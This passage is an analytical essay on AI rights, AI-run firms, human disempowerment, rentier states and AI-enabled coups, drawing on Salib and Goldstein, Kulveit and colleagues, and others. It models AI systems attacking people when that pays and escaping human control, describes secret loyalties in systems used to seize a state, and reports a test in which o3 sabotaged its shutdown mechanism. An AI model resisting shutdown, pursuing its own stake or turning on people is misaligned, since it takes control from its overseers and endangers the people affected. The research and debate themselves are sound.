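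A second supplier can protect a country better than a higher income can. In the example, if the country could switch to another supplier and still have an income of 106, the first supplier could raise its price by no more than 2. Open-weight models can provide such a fallback, but before the threat came, the country would need to have enough chips, electricity and trained people to run them.

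## AI systems as owners and contracting parties

Somebody owns every AI system in use today, usually the company that trained it. The law could instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that people would deal with them much as they deal with foreign companies. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend this mainly as a way to prevent a war between people and AI. Their argument depends on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

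Under current law, an AI system has neither rights nor duties. Its owner may copy it, retrain it or delete it. If an AI promised a firm a vaccine design in return for computing time, the firm could take the design and refuse to provide the computing time. If the firm did provide it, the AI's owner could keep it.

### The one-off conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead and have some goals that people don't share. They treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting the AI systems down or retraining them to have different goals, while AI systems attack by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. Both players would aim for a permanent result, because an opponent that was only partly defeated could strike back.

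| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. The figures are the same for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

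Under a law against deleting AI systems, people could still make an AI work for them but would have to treat it better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This works only because there is 5,000 to divide. If a successful attack were worth 3,999, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People also give up something every day by keeping the protection, so the AI has good reason to expect them to withdraw it.

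### How repeated trade changes the payoffs

Humans and AI systems can't rely on a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack, but courts could enforce small contracts between them. Suppose each side gains 3 when an AI delivers a vaccine design and a firm provides computing time in return. Without a court, either could gain 5 by taking what the other provides and giving nothing. Both expect this, so they don't trade and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

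Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while a successful attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. This is Salib and Goldstein's central result, and it explains why they prefer contract rights to protection from deletion. Voluntary trade benefits both sides, whereas protection takes something from people and gives it to the AI.

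Peace still isn't guaranteed. A side that expects an attack should attack too, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Let V be what each side expects to gain from trading in total, and q the chance that the other side will trade peacefully. Trading is the better choice if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

When V is above 5,000, this is the same as q > 1,000/(V − 4,000). Each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure of the other if V is 5,001, but only 17 per cent sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Because people could profit by commanding a weak AI, paying it instead would be a costly, and so believable, sign that they meant to go on trading.

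The figure of 1,667 trades also assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is too optimistic. Suppose there is a chance d after each trade that trading ends, perhaps because a newer AI does the work more cheaply. The expected total is then

V = gain per trade ÷ d

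With a gain of 3 and a d of 0.1 per cent, V is 3,000, and no number of further trades can raise it to 5,000. Trading beats a surprise attack only if d is below 0.06 per cent. At one trade a day, the chance that trading ends in any given year must be below about one in five. AI companies release better models far more often than once every five years. More frequent or more valuable trades would make the condition easier to meet.

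There is some evidence that trade keeps the peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had similar abilities, so the findings are weak evidence about trade with a much more capable partner.

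### Which rights, and which duties

An AI needs property rights to benefit from a contract, since otherwise somebody could confiscate what it earned. It also needs the right to sue for deliberate harm, or people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein support few rights beyond these. They oppose a general right to privacy, because either side, human or AI, is more likely to misjudge a fight if it can't tell how strong the other is. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and unsupervised copying, either of which could quickly make AI systems much more powerful. They take no firm position on voting rights, and point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in the United States without being able to vote there.

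If AI systems owned property, they would have something to lose, so courts could effectively punish them with fines or bans from a line of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. AI systems might also have to disclose how they use their computing power.

These duties are meant to address the danger that an AI could trade peacefully for years, grow rich, become strong enough to do without people and then attack. By then, people would have no chance of winning a war they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein reply that, without rights for AI, war would come almost at once, so rights would at worst delay it. This reply holds only if people and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If developers could keep AI systems under control, or train them to share human goals closely enough,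 there would be no early war to prevent, and giving the systems wealth could create the danger it was meant to remove.

### When people have little left to trade

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing AI systems want. At first people would own nearly all the land, factories and chips, but they could sell each of these only once. After that they would have to offer their work. Because of comparative advantage, AI systems might still buy some of that work, though possibly at a very low price.

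Whether an AI would gain from hiring people depends largely on which resource it is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could hire them to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. If it is short of energy and needs less of it than people do for the same work, it would do better to keep the energy and, in Salib and Goldstein's phrase, "let humans starve in the dark".

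In the game, cooperation fails well before people become completely useless. In the table, there is a 0.01 per cent chance after each trade that trading ends, and the other payoffs are unchanged.

| AI's gain per trade | Its expected total from trading | How sure it must be that people will trade peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 4% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | It attacks however sure it is |

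Once the AI gains less than 0.5 from each trade, a surprise attack is worth more to it than all the trade it can expect, even if people still gain enormously from every vaccine. People could offer the AI better terms only if they still had something it wanted.

The amount a war would destroy also affects which deals each side will accept. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If we change their numbers so that the AI is 90 per cent likely to win and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, the AI can expect 85.5 per cent from fighting. It will then accept peace only if people keep less than 14.5 per cent. Both sides still prefer a deal, but people lose most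 of their economic power even without a war.

People could improve their position by ensuring that AI systems would lose more by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems tried to take over. That might work, but people's share would then depend on their ability to do damage, and they would have to maintain that ability against an opponent with a strong reason to remove it.

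### Lasting identities and AI-run corporations

A long series of trades also requires a trader who will still exist, with much the same goals, when the later trades take place. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why this is difficult for AI systems. It describes a hypothetical assistant that tries to speed up a home internet connection by starting 17 copies of itself, consulting another company's model and using some cheap open-weight ones, many of which exist only briefly. If one of them uses a defence contractor's network without permission, it is hard to decide which AI to punish. A fine deters nobody if the copy no longer exists, and if several copies share the same goals, the guilty one can hand its money to another before the court acts.

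There is some evidence that AI systems try to keep themselves running. In initial tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they would never run again. But o3 resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Because this goal changes so easily with wording, it is a poor basis for predicting what an AI will do over thousands of trades.

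Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. A public registry would record its owners and the digital keys that authorise its actions. The AI manager with the master key could give other systems narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid key would count as the company's act, so a court wouldn't need to know which copy of an AI system had acted. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for running the company with too little money.

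An AI manager that gave the master key to a system with different goals could lose everything the company owned. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to share control only with systems whose goals match their own. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with steady aims. This is plausible, but the process favors companies that keep their assets, whether or not their aims are good for people.

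Existing law goes part of the way towards letting AI systems own property and make contracts. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making registration compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, because a voluntary system relies on people checking the registry before they deal with an agent, and criminals and accident victims don't do this.

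A-corps don't give AI systems the secure stake that the trading game requires, because people would still own the companies and could take all the profits as dividends. Arbel and colleagues admit this in a note, and suggest that owners of a successful company might let its AI managers spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But the owners could stop paying this salary at will, so their promise would be much like a promise not to delete an AI. An A-corp makes AI systems easier to hold responsible and keeps people as owners, whereas giving the systems their own property might make them more cooperative, but people would not get that ownership back.

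### AI agents in business

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tested a very modest version of an AI-run firm. With the testing company Andon Labs, it let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the shelves. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. The shop lost money. The model passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

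Later that year, newer models with better tools did much better, and the business mostly made a profit. But the models were still ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

In November 2025, Microsoft tested AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. A hundred agents bought meals and home repairs for imaginary customers from 300 agents that represented businesses. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering something better. Some models also sent money to sellers that hid malicious instructions in their messages.

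Salib and Goldstein note that most American states let children cancel their contracts, because children would often agree to foolish ones. The agents of 2025 arguably needed the same protection. Current models are far more capable, so these mistakes are weak evidence about what AI agents would do now. More importantly, the agents kept none of the profits, so the experiments tested whether AI systems could do business but not whether owning something would make them more cooperative.

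### The economic case for paying AI systems

In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib compare an economy in which companies own all AI workers to one that runs on serfs. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because somebody else takes the results. They can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful, and courts find it harder to hold them responsible for their actions. One study they cite found that after Russia abolished serfdom, its industrial output rose by 39 to 86 per cent and its national output by nearly 18 per cent. Another found that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

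The comparison is weaker than those figures suggest. Serfs got tired and had lives of their own, while a developer can train an AI to work hard and run as many copies as its chips allow. East Germany's power stations also differed from West Germany's in many ways besides their workers' freedom. Goldstein and Salib doubt that OpenAI would let its best models work as researchers for Anthropic, and they are probably right. But a worker usually has one job at a time, while an AI company can sell the same model to thousands of firms at once, at prices that help show where it is most valuable.

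The argument is stronger if AI systems have goals of their own and hold back effort when the work doesn't serve them. Supervising systems that think faster than their supervisors would be expensive and might not work. Windfall Trust suggests that developers could still recover their costs by taking a share of what their AI systems earned.

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI systems with property would consume some of what the economy produces. In their example the systems take half, so people come out ahead only once output is more than double what it would have been without AI rights. That would take about 72 years if rights raised annual growth from 3 to 4 per cent, and less than nine if they raised it from 20 to 30 per cent. But the systems' share could grow if they saved more than people did. If it reached 90 per cent, output would have to be ten times what it would have been without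 AI rights for people to break even. Goldstein and Salib would tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether people or AI systems held them, which assumes the government could still collect the tax.

They also observe that unfree labour lasted partly because it made its owners very rich, even though it made nearly everyone else poorer. AI companies would have a similar reason to resist giving up their claim on everything their systems earn. If they succeeded, the gains would stay with the companies' owners. Otherwise, many of the gains would go to the AI systems, which would become new, non-human owners in the economy.

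### Whether AI systems would want to keep the law

Patel argues that people will eventually own shares and collect taxes in an economy where AI systems do nearly everything better than people do. He says the shares and the right to tax will be worthless unless the laws behind them survive, so people should make sure that AI systems do well under those laws. He compares the systems to American workers on good salaries, who by his estimate give up about a fifth of their income to support the old. Most wouldn't choose to help a millionaire pensioner in Illinois, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse. They might well leave if the tax rate were 99 per cent, or if the law forbade them to work.

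Patel thinks people will start in a strong bargaining position because they own the factories, power stations and computers. AI-run firms could try to build a separate economy in the desert, but firms that leased existing factories would grow faster and outcompete them. This argument is convincing for the early years, but it weakens as AI systems build or buy their own factories, just as the gains from trade shrink in Salib and Goldstein's game.

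The pension comparison also leaves out several reasons workers put up with the tax. They expect to grow old, many have parents who would otherwise need their help, and pensioners vote in large numbers. An AI will never become a human pensioner, so its only reasons to pay would be the threat of punishment and the convenience of the existing system. Patel has a point that a moderate tax is safer than an extreme one, because it gives AI systems less to gain by escaping.

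A better reason to expect AI systems to respect the law is that they may need it to deal with each other. Two AI-run firms with different goals would want a way to enforce contracts and prevent theft. Arbel and colleagues argue that such firms would also help to stop any AI that tried to overthrow the legal order they relied on. This argument requires many AI systems with conflicting interests. Salib and Goldstein's game has only one AI player, and they think it plausible that copies of the first human-level system would act as a single decision-maker. Copies that acted this way would not need courts to settle disputes among themselves.

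Even AI systems that needed law might not need it to protect people. European colonists in North America enforced property rights strictly among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. AI systems could likewise keep their own contracts and cancel human claims. They might hold back for fear that those who joined in robbing people would be robbed next, like the allies in Davidson's example who worry about a second round of exclusions. That fear would be stronger if people and AI systems held the same kinds of shares, under the same rules and in the same registries. Cancelling the human claims would then cast doubt on the rest, whereas a separate allowance for people would be much easier to cut off.

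## Whether human ownership and political power would last

Even if the law barred AI systems from owning anything, and people held every share, patent and plot of land, people would still need their titles to stay valid. Most economic models assume that they will. This is reasonable while courts and governments stay much as they are, but full automation would probably change both.

### What a property title depends on

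A shareholder's title is an entry in a register, and it is valuable because clerks, judges and police officers do their jobs. If the company refuses to pay her dividend, she can sue, a judge can order it to pay, and officers can seize its assets if it still refuses. Her title becomes worthless if a government tells these officials to stop and they obey, as happened to many owners under colonial and communist governments.

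Even a small yearly risk of cancellation matters over the generations that Trammell and Patel have in mind. A title with a 1 per cent risk each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. At 3 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could take over the work of courts and police. AI systems already help to draft contracts, and they might later write statutes and decide cases. The law could then become too complicated for anybody to use without AI. A shareholder might need one system to find out whether the share register was right, another to argue her case and a third to judge it, and she could not independently check any of them.

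Kulveit and colleagues also think automated government might reduce petty corruption, so property titles could be safer from day to day. But human officials usually fail one at a time, whereas if a single system kept every register and ran every court, whoever controlled it could cancel every title with one order.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys people and the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that such AI would escape human control. If it stayed under control, he expects abundance would change people's idea of property.

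Thompson's objection makes it less likely that today's fortunes will last for centuries, but it doesn't show that most people would benefit from the change. If AI escaped control, rich and poor alike could lose their property. If people rewrote the law, the result would depend on who still had the political power to do so. Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material needs, but the owners could decide to stop meeting those needs.

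### What happened to the landowners

People could also lose economic power without anyone revoking their property rights. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares them to the aristocrats who owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution. They also controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed a lot of capital, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to keep their power. Within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role, often without a revolution.

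One reason is that most of the new wealth came from firms that hadn't existed before. An aristocrat could not buy a share of every future factory, and many industrialists started with a small loan and paid for their growth from profits, so they hardly needed aristocratic investors. Index funds don't fully solve this problem, because they hold established companies and miss most start-ups.

Landlords also didn't know what their land was worth to an industrialist. Suppose a field earned £100 a year beyond what the tenant farmer needed to live on. The landlord knew this and could charge nearly £100 in rent. A factory on the same field might have earned £1,000, but the landlord didn't know that, and other landlords would have accepted a little over £100, so the industrialist could keep nearly £900. Firms run by AI could keep part of their gains in the same way, because human investors wouldn't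 know how much to ask for.

The essay argues that any such leak, even 1 per cent, must eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. To see how fast this would happen, suppose people own all capital at first and reinvest everything they earn. A fraction ℓ of the gains on their capital leaks to AI systems, which also reinvest everything. After total capital has doubled n times,

human share of capital = 2^(−ℓn)

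Ten doublings make the economy's capital about 1,000 times as large:

| Part of people's gains that leaks | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth, as a multiple of its old level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 955 |
| 10% | 50% | 512 |
| 50% | 3% | 32 |

A leak of 1 per cent would therefore take a very long time to matter. But the essay suggests that established owners have probably captured less than half of the value in most new sectors, and a leak of that size would drastically shrink people's share, even while leaving them 32 times as rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people prosper but have less and less control over what the economy does. The calculation is too optimistic in that it ignores people spending some of their income. It also assumes that AI systems can keep what leaks to them. If human founders got it instead, capital would only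 move from some people to others.

Owners might lose practical control well before they lost their shares. Managers already know a company far better than its shareholders do, and AI managers would have even more information, work faster and coordinate more easily with each other.

Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that most noble families have dropped out of the upper class. In the 18th century, nobles numbered perhaps 3 to 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people, far more than live off inherited estates today. Neither side had good data on what became of the typical family. The comparison with nobles is more convincing as evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor, and the essay accepts that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did. But aristocrats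 who lost their rents could find a profession, which people in a fully automated economy could not.

Loyal AI would weaken the comparison much more. One reader imagined aristocrats who owned a given percentage of all capital and also had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their share. If AI systems served their owners that faithfully, and were just as capable as systems that didn't, the owners would have no managers to fear and would know as much as any rival. This is a good reply for people who own capital, but everyone else would still depend on the government.

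### Why governments have needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways people influence governments and markets. They do so explicitly by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly because governments and markets cannot function unless enough people work. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people underestimate it because they have never had to live without it.

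Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the same idea to states and companies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. For a government that cares about nothing else, spending on a citizen makes sense if

T + P > s

where s is the cost, T is the extra tax that the spending eventually brings in, and P is what the government gains in security from votes won or unrest avoided.

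Suppose a child's schooling costs the government $120,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000, of which the government takes 30 per cent. The extra tax revenue, T, is $150,000, so the schooling pays for itself even if P is zero. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $50,000 to her earnings, T falls to $15,000, and the government needs other reasons worth $105,000 to fund it. It may well have them, since parents vote. But the decision then depends on politics, whereas before, even a dictator had a financial reason to educate people.

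AI could reduce P as well. Governments have relied on soldiers and police officers, who have relatives among the population they police and can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated weapons have no such family ties, and automated surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it began.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that people's power depends on their usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more inclusive government partly to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Drago and Laine give an older example from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and power became centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, so massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread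 out, and economic inequality fell. On this pattern, AI that needed scarce chips and few people would be more likely to centralise power, as bronze did.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a related explanation of why elites extended the vote. A ruling class facing a revolution could promise to share its wealth, but could break that promise once the threat passed. Giving people the vote was more convincing because it was harder to undo. This suggests that AI would be most dangerous to people who don't yet have political rights, since their rulers would have less reason to grant any. Where people already vote, somebody would have to take that right away or make it meaningless to exclude them from power, and citizens would have some chance to prevent this.

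### What oil states show

Several countries, known as rentier states, already live largely on income that their citizens do little to produce. They are the closest thing to a test of the argument, and the results are mixed.

Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule them for decades came to power. Each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

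A government that depends little on taxpayers can therefore neglect its people, but it doesn't have to. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity largely to the threat of revolt, so in the formula P stayed high when T was low. If AI makes revolts easy to defeat, governments could lose this reason to be generous.

Norway's government neither neglected its citizens nor feared a revolution. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil*, the law defined the country's oil and gas as common property before production began, and the state has since taken about 80 per cent of the resource rent. It put most of the money into a fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They accept that Norway escaped the resource curse but doubt that others can copy it, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. They cite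 a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This is more encouraging than Drago and Laine allow. Several of the countries that lead in AI are old democracies, which would start from a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But Norway has always needed its people. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still work, pay income tax and serve in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a great deal of unearned income, but there is no example yet of one surviving when its government didn't need its people.

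Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their measure, a share closer to that of the oil states would mean that the curse was taking hold. But Norway would have met that test long ago, and its democracy still works, so the measure is useful only alongside evidence about how well elections and courts work.

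AI also differs from oil because AI companies would have power over the government: unlike oil wells, they can lobby or move abroad. A government that lived on taxes from three or four of these companies might come to depend less on its citizens and much more on the companies.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people used one kind of power to make up for losing another, they would depend more heavily on the kind they had left. If wages disappeared, for example, voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. But people would then rely on the government for their income, while the government would no longer rely on them for revenue. A single bad government could do more harm than before, because it could threaten to stop the payments.

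Companies that gained from automation could also use their profits for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If people increasingly got their news, advice and even friendship from AI systems, whoever shaped those systems could influence what voters wanted. Nobody has to plan this in Kulveit and colleagues' account. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers to one that didn't, and a general who did the same might lose a war. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system followed its instructions properly.

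In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people can't secure even basic necessities. AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy, and a state that no longer needs them doesn't intervene. The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain part of the argument, because a very rich economy could feed everyone at trivial cost, and even a small remaining human share of capital would pay for it. Absolute disempowerment would happen only if people lost nearly all their property and political influence and nobody with power cared enough to help.

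### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this slow decline is implausible because people would fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out feedback that would correct it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

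He also stresses that people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Likewise, workers who expected AI to end their bargaining power might strike or vote for strict limits on AI before that happened. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

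The criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts at correction and expect many to backfire. But Jedlička is probably right about the timing. People will have most of their leverage early on, when the economy still needs them, and a frightened public could use it to write protections into law. Those protections might not last, though. Drago and Laine point out that competition between states limits how each can organise itself. A country that kept people in its factories and army could fall behind one that didn't. Conflict could also end badly for the people who started it.

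Patel gives a different reason to doubt that people must lose control to cleverer machines. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, because Stalin would then count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was powerful because he held an office and many people carried out his orders. An AI system, however clever, does not start with such a position. This is reassuring about a single brilliant system, but less so about gradual disempowerment, in which people hand such offices to AI systems.

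People who produce nothing might still have power because they can cause disruption. They could block roads, occupy government buildings or damage the cables that supply a data centre, and a government might pay a lot to avoid this. If an uprising would cost the government $50 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of happening, preventing it is worth up to $10 billion. If AI surveillance cuts the chance to 1 per cent, preventing it is worth no more than $500 million.

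For that reason, Drago and Laine give little weight to the power to disrupt, and they add that a government can withdraw its concessions once the danger has passed. They may be too pessimistic about the first few decades, when an automated economy would have many exposed power lines and few robots to guard them. But the ability to disrupt is mainly useful for resisting harm, and it is a poor way for people to decide what the economy should produce.

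### How a small group could seize a state

AI that faithfully obeys its owners could protect them, but it could also remove a check on rulers that protects everyone else. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them, and many coups have failed because too few of these people went along. If AI systems did these people's jobs and obeyed whoever was in charge, a small group could take or hold power without their cooperation.

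Stead and Hobbs describe several ways such a group could get control of the systems. It might build up a lead in AI over years, or gain one suddenly if AI began to improve itself. It could also take over systems that others had built, by hacking them, making them loyal to particular people or commandeering them under legal powers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar likewise warn about systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and capabilities that only a few people can use. Secret loyalties are especially troubling because a government could buy and test a system without discovering whom it would ultimately obey.

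Seizing power differs from concentrating it through markets. A company that sells 90 per cent of the world's AI may be extremely rich, but a court can still fine it and a parliament can break it up. A group that controls a country's automated army might own very little at first, but it could then take what it wanted, with no court left to stop it. Market concentration usually takes years and happens in public, whereas a coup could be over in days. A coup would also threaten wealthy shareholders, whose ownership would last only as long as the new rulers found it useful.

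Concentration among AI suppliers could make a coup easier. If one company supplied the AI for a country's army, police and civil service, a few of its employees might be able to take over the state, even if the company had never broken a law. Several competing suppliers would make this harder, because the conspirators would have to corrupt every supplier's systems or defeat the ones they had not corrupted.

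AI systems could also refuse orders to help with a coup, as some soldiers have done. That would restore part of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide now. But developers would have to build systems that sometimes disobey the people in charge of them, and someone would have to decide in advance which orders the systems should refuse.

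## Ways to spread ownership and income

Secure property rights are of little use to households that own nothing. If those households also lost their wages, they would need a claim on the income from AI. Governments could give them money or a stake in the capital that produces this income. A stake might also give them some control over that capital.

### Cash, public funds and individual shares

Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Under a universal basic income, the government taxes capital owners and pays everyone cash. A public wealth fund, usually called a sovereign wealth fund, holds shares on behalf of the state, which can pass the dividends on to citizens. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves, for example in an index fund.

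| | Who owns the asset? | Who votes or directs it? | Can recipients sell it? | What can a hostile government do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Private owners | Private owners, within the law | They have nothing to sell, and the law may stop them borrowing against future payments | Stop the next payment |
| Public fund | The state | Officials who run the fund | No | Keep the dividends and use the votes for its own ends |
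| Individual capital | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Yes, unless the law restricts sales | Confiscate or freeze millions of holdings |

A person could receive the same $10,000 a year as a cash payment from the government, a payout from a public fund that owns shares, or a 5 per cent return on $200,000 of their own shares. If the AI companies moved abroad, the government might lose the tax revenue that paid for the cash, but the fund and the individual shareholders would still be entitled to their dividends.

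Trammell and Ho think a public fund might give citizens more say over companies than their own shares would, if citizens really can replace the people who run the fund. Millions of small shareholders rarely vote together, whereas a fund can vote as one large owner.

A government could also pay cash and let people decide whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead: people used to living on wages may save too little, concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, and some investments are cheaper to manage on a large scale. The possible harm to others is also a reason to limit selling, because the seller gets the whole price while everyone bears the political risk if a few buyers end up with most of the shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people quickly sold theirs for very little. But people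 who can't sell their shares can't use them to pay for an emergency.

In the most extreme version that Trammell and Ho consider, each citizen would own some equipment and have a switch to shut it down. This would restore something like the power to strike. They accept that it could be immensely dangerous if done badly, since a hacker who took control of the switches could stop much of the economy.

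### Alaska's fund

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund since 1982. The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026 and had earned 12.42 per cent over the previous year (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal*, 2026). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). More than 600,000 people are due to receive it (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The fund therefore holds about $150,000 per recipient, and the dividend is less than 1 per cent of that.

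Much more of the money goes on public services. The fund transferred $3.8 billion to the state budget in the year to June, and in an ordinary year it covers 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of running the state, according to the Juneau Independent.

A formula set the dividend until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker cut it by almost half during a budget crisis. The state's highest court upheld the cut, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as quoted by infonews.ca. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

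Alaska's fund is good evidence that a public fund can last for decades, but also that its recipients depend on politicians. If residents had owned the shares individually, Governor Walker could not have reduced their income with a budget veto. But their votes still seem to matter, and a government that no longer had to win elections could have cut the dividend much further.

### Taxing capital and inheritances

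A government needs money to create a fund or pay cash. Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital. They expect this tax to become easier to justify while democracy lasts, because society would no longer need to reward hard work and because people generally see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

In the earlier example of two families, one family's wealth grew by 9 per cent a year and the other's by 4 per cent. An annual tax of 5 per cent on the first family's wealth would stop the gap from widening.

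The main objection is that this would slow growth. Long-run growth now depends largely on better technology, but in a fully automated economy it would depend much more on how much owners reinvest. Suppose the government gives the revenue to the second family, which spends it. A 5 per cent tax initially raises five times as much as a 1 per cent tax. But the first family's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year under the higher tax and 8 per cent under the lower one, so after about 43 years the lower tax raises more. The lower tax may therefore be better for giving poorer people as much money as possible in the long run, but the higher tax is better for stopping a few families from owning nearly everything.

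Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes would discourage saving less, because most people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. By one estimate they cite, about half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend. They would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child at birth. This is a good way to spread ownership when people die at the usual age. But the tax would collect little from trusts that last for centuries or from people who lived much longer, so it couldn't replace a tax on capital.

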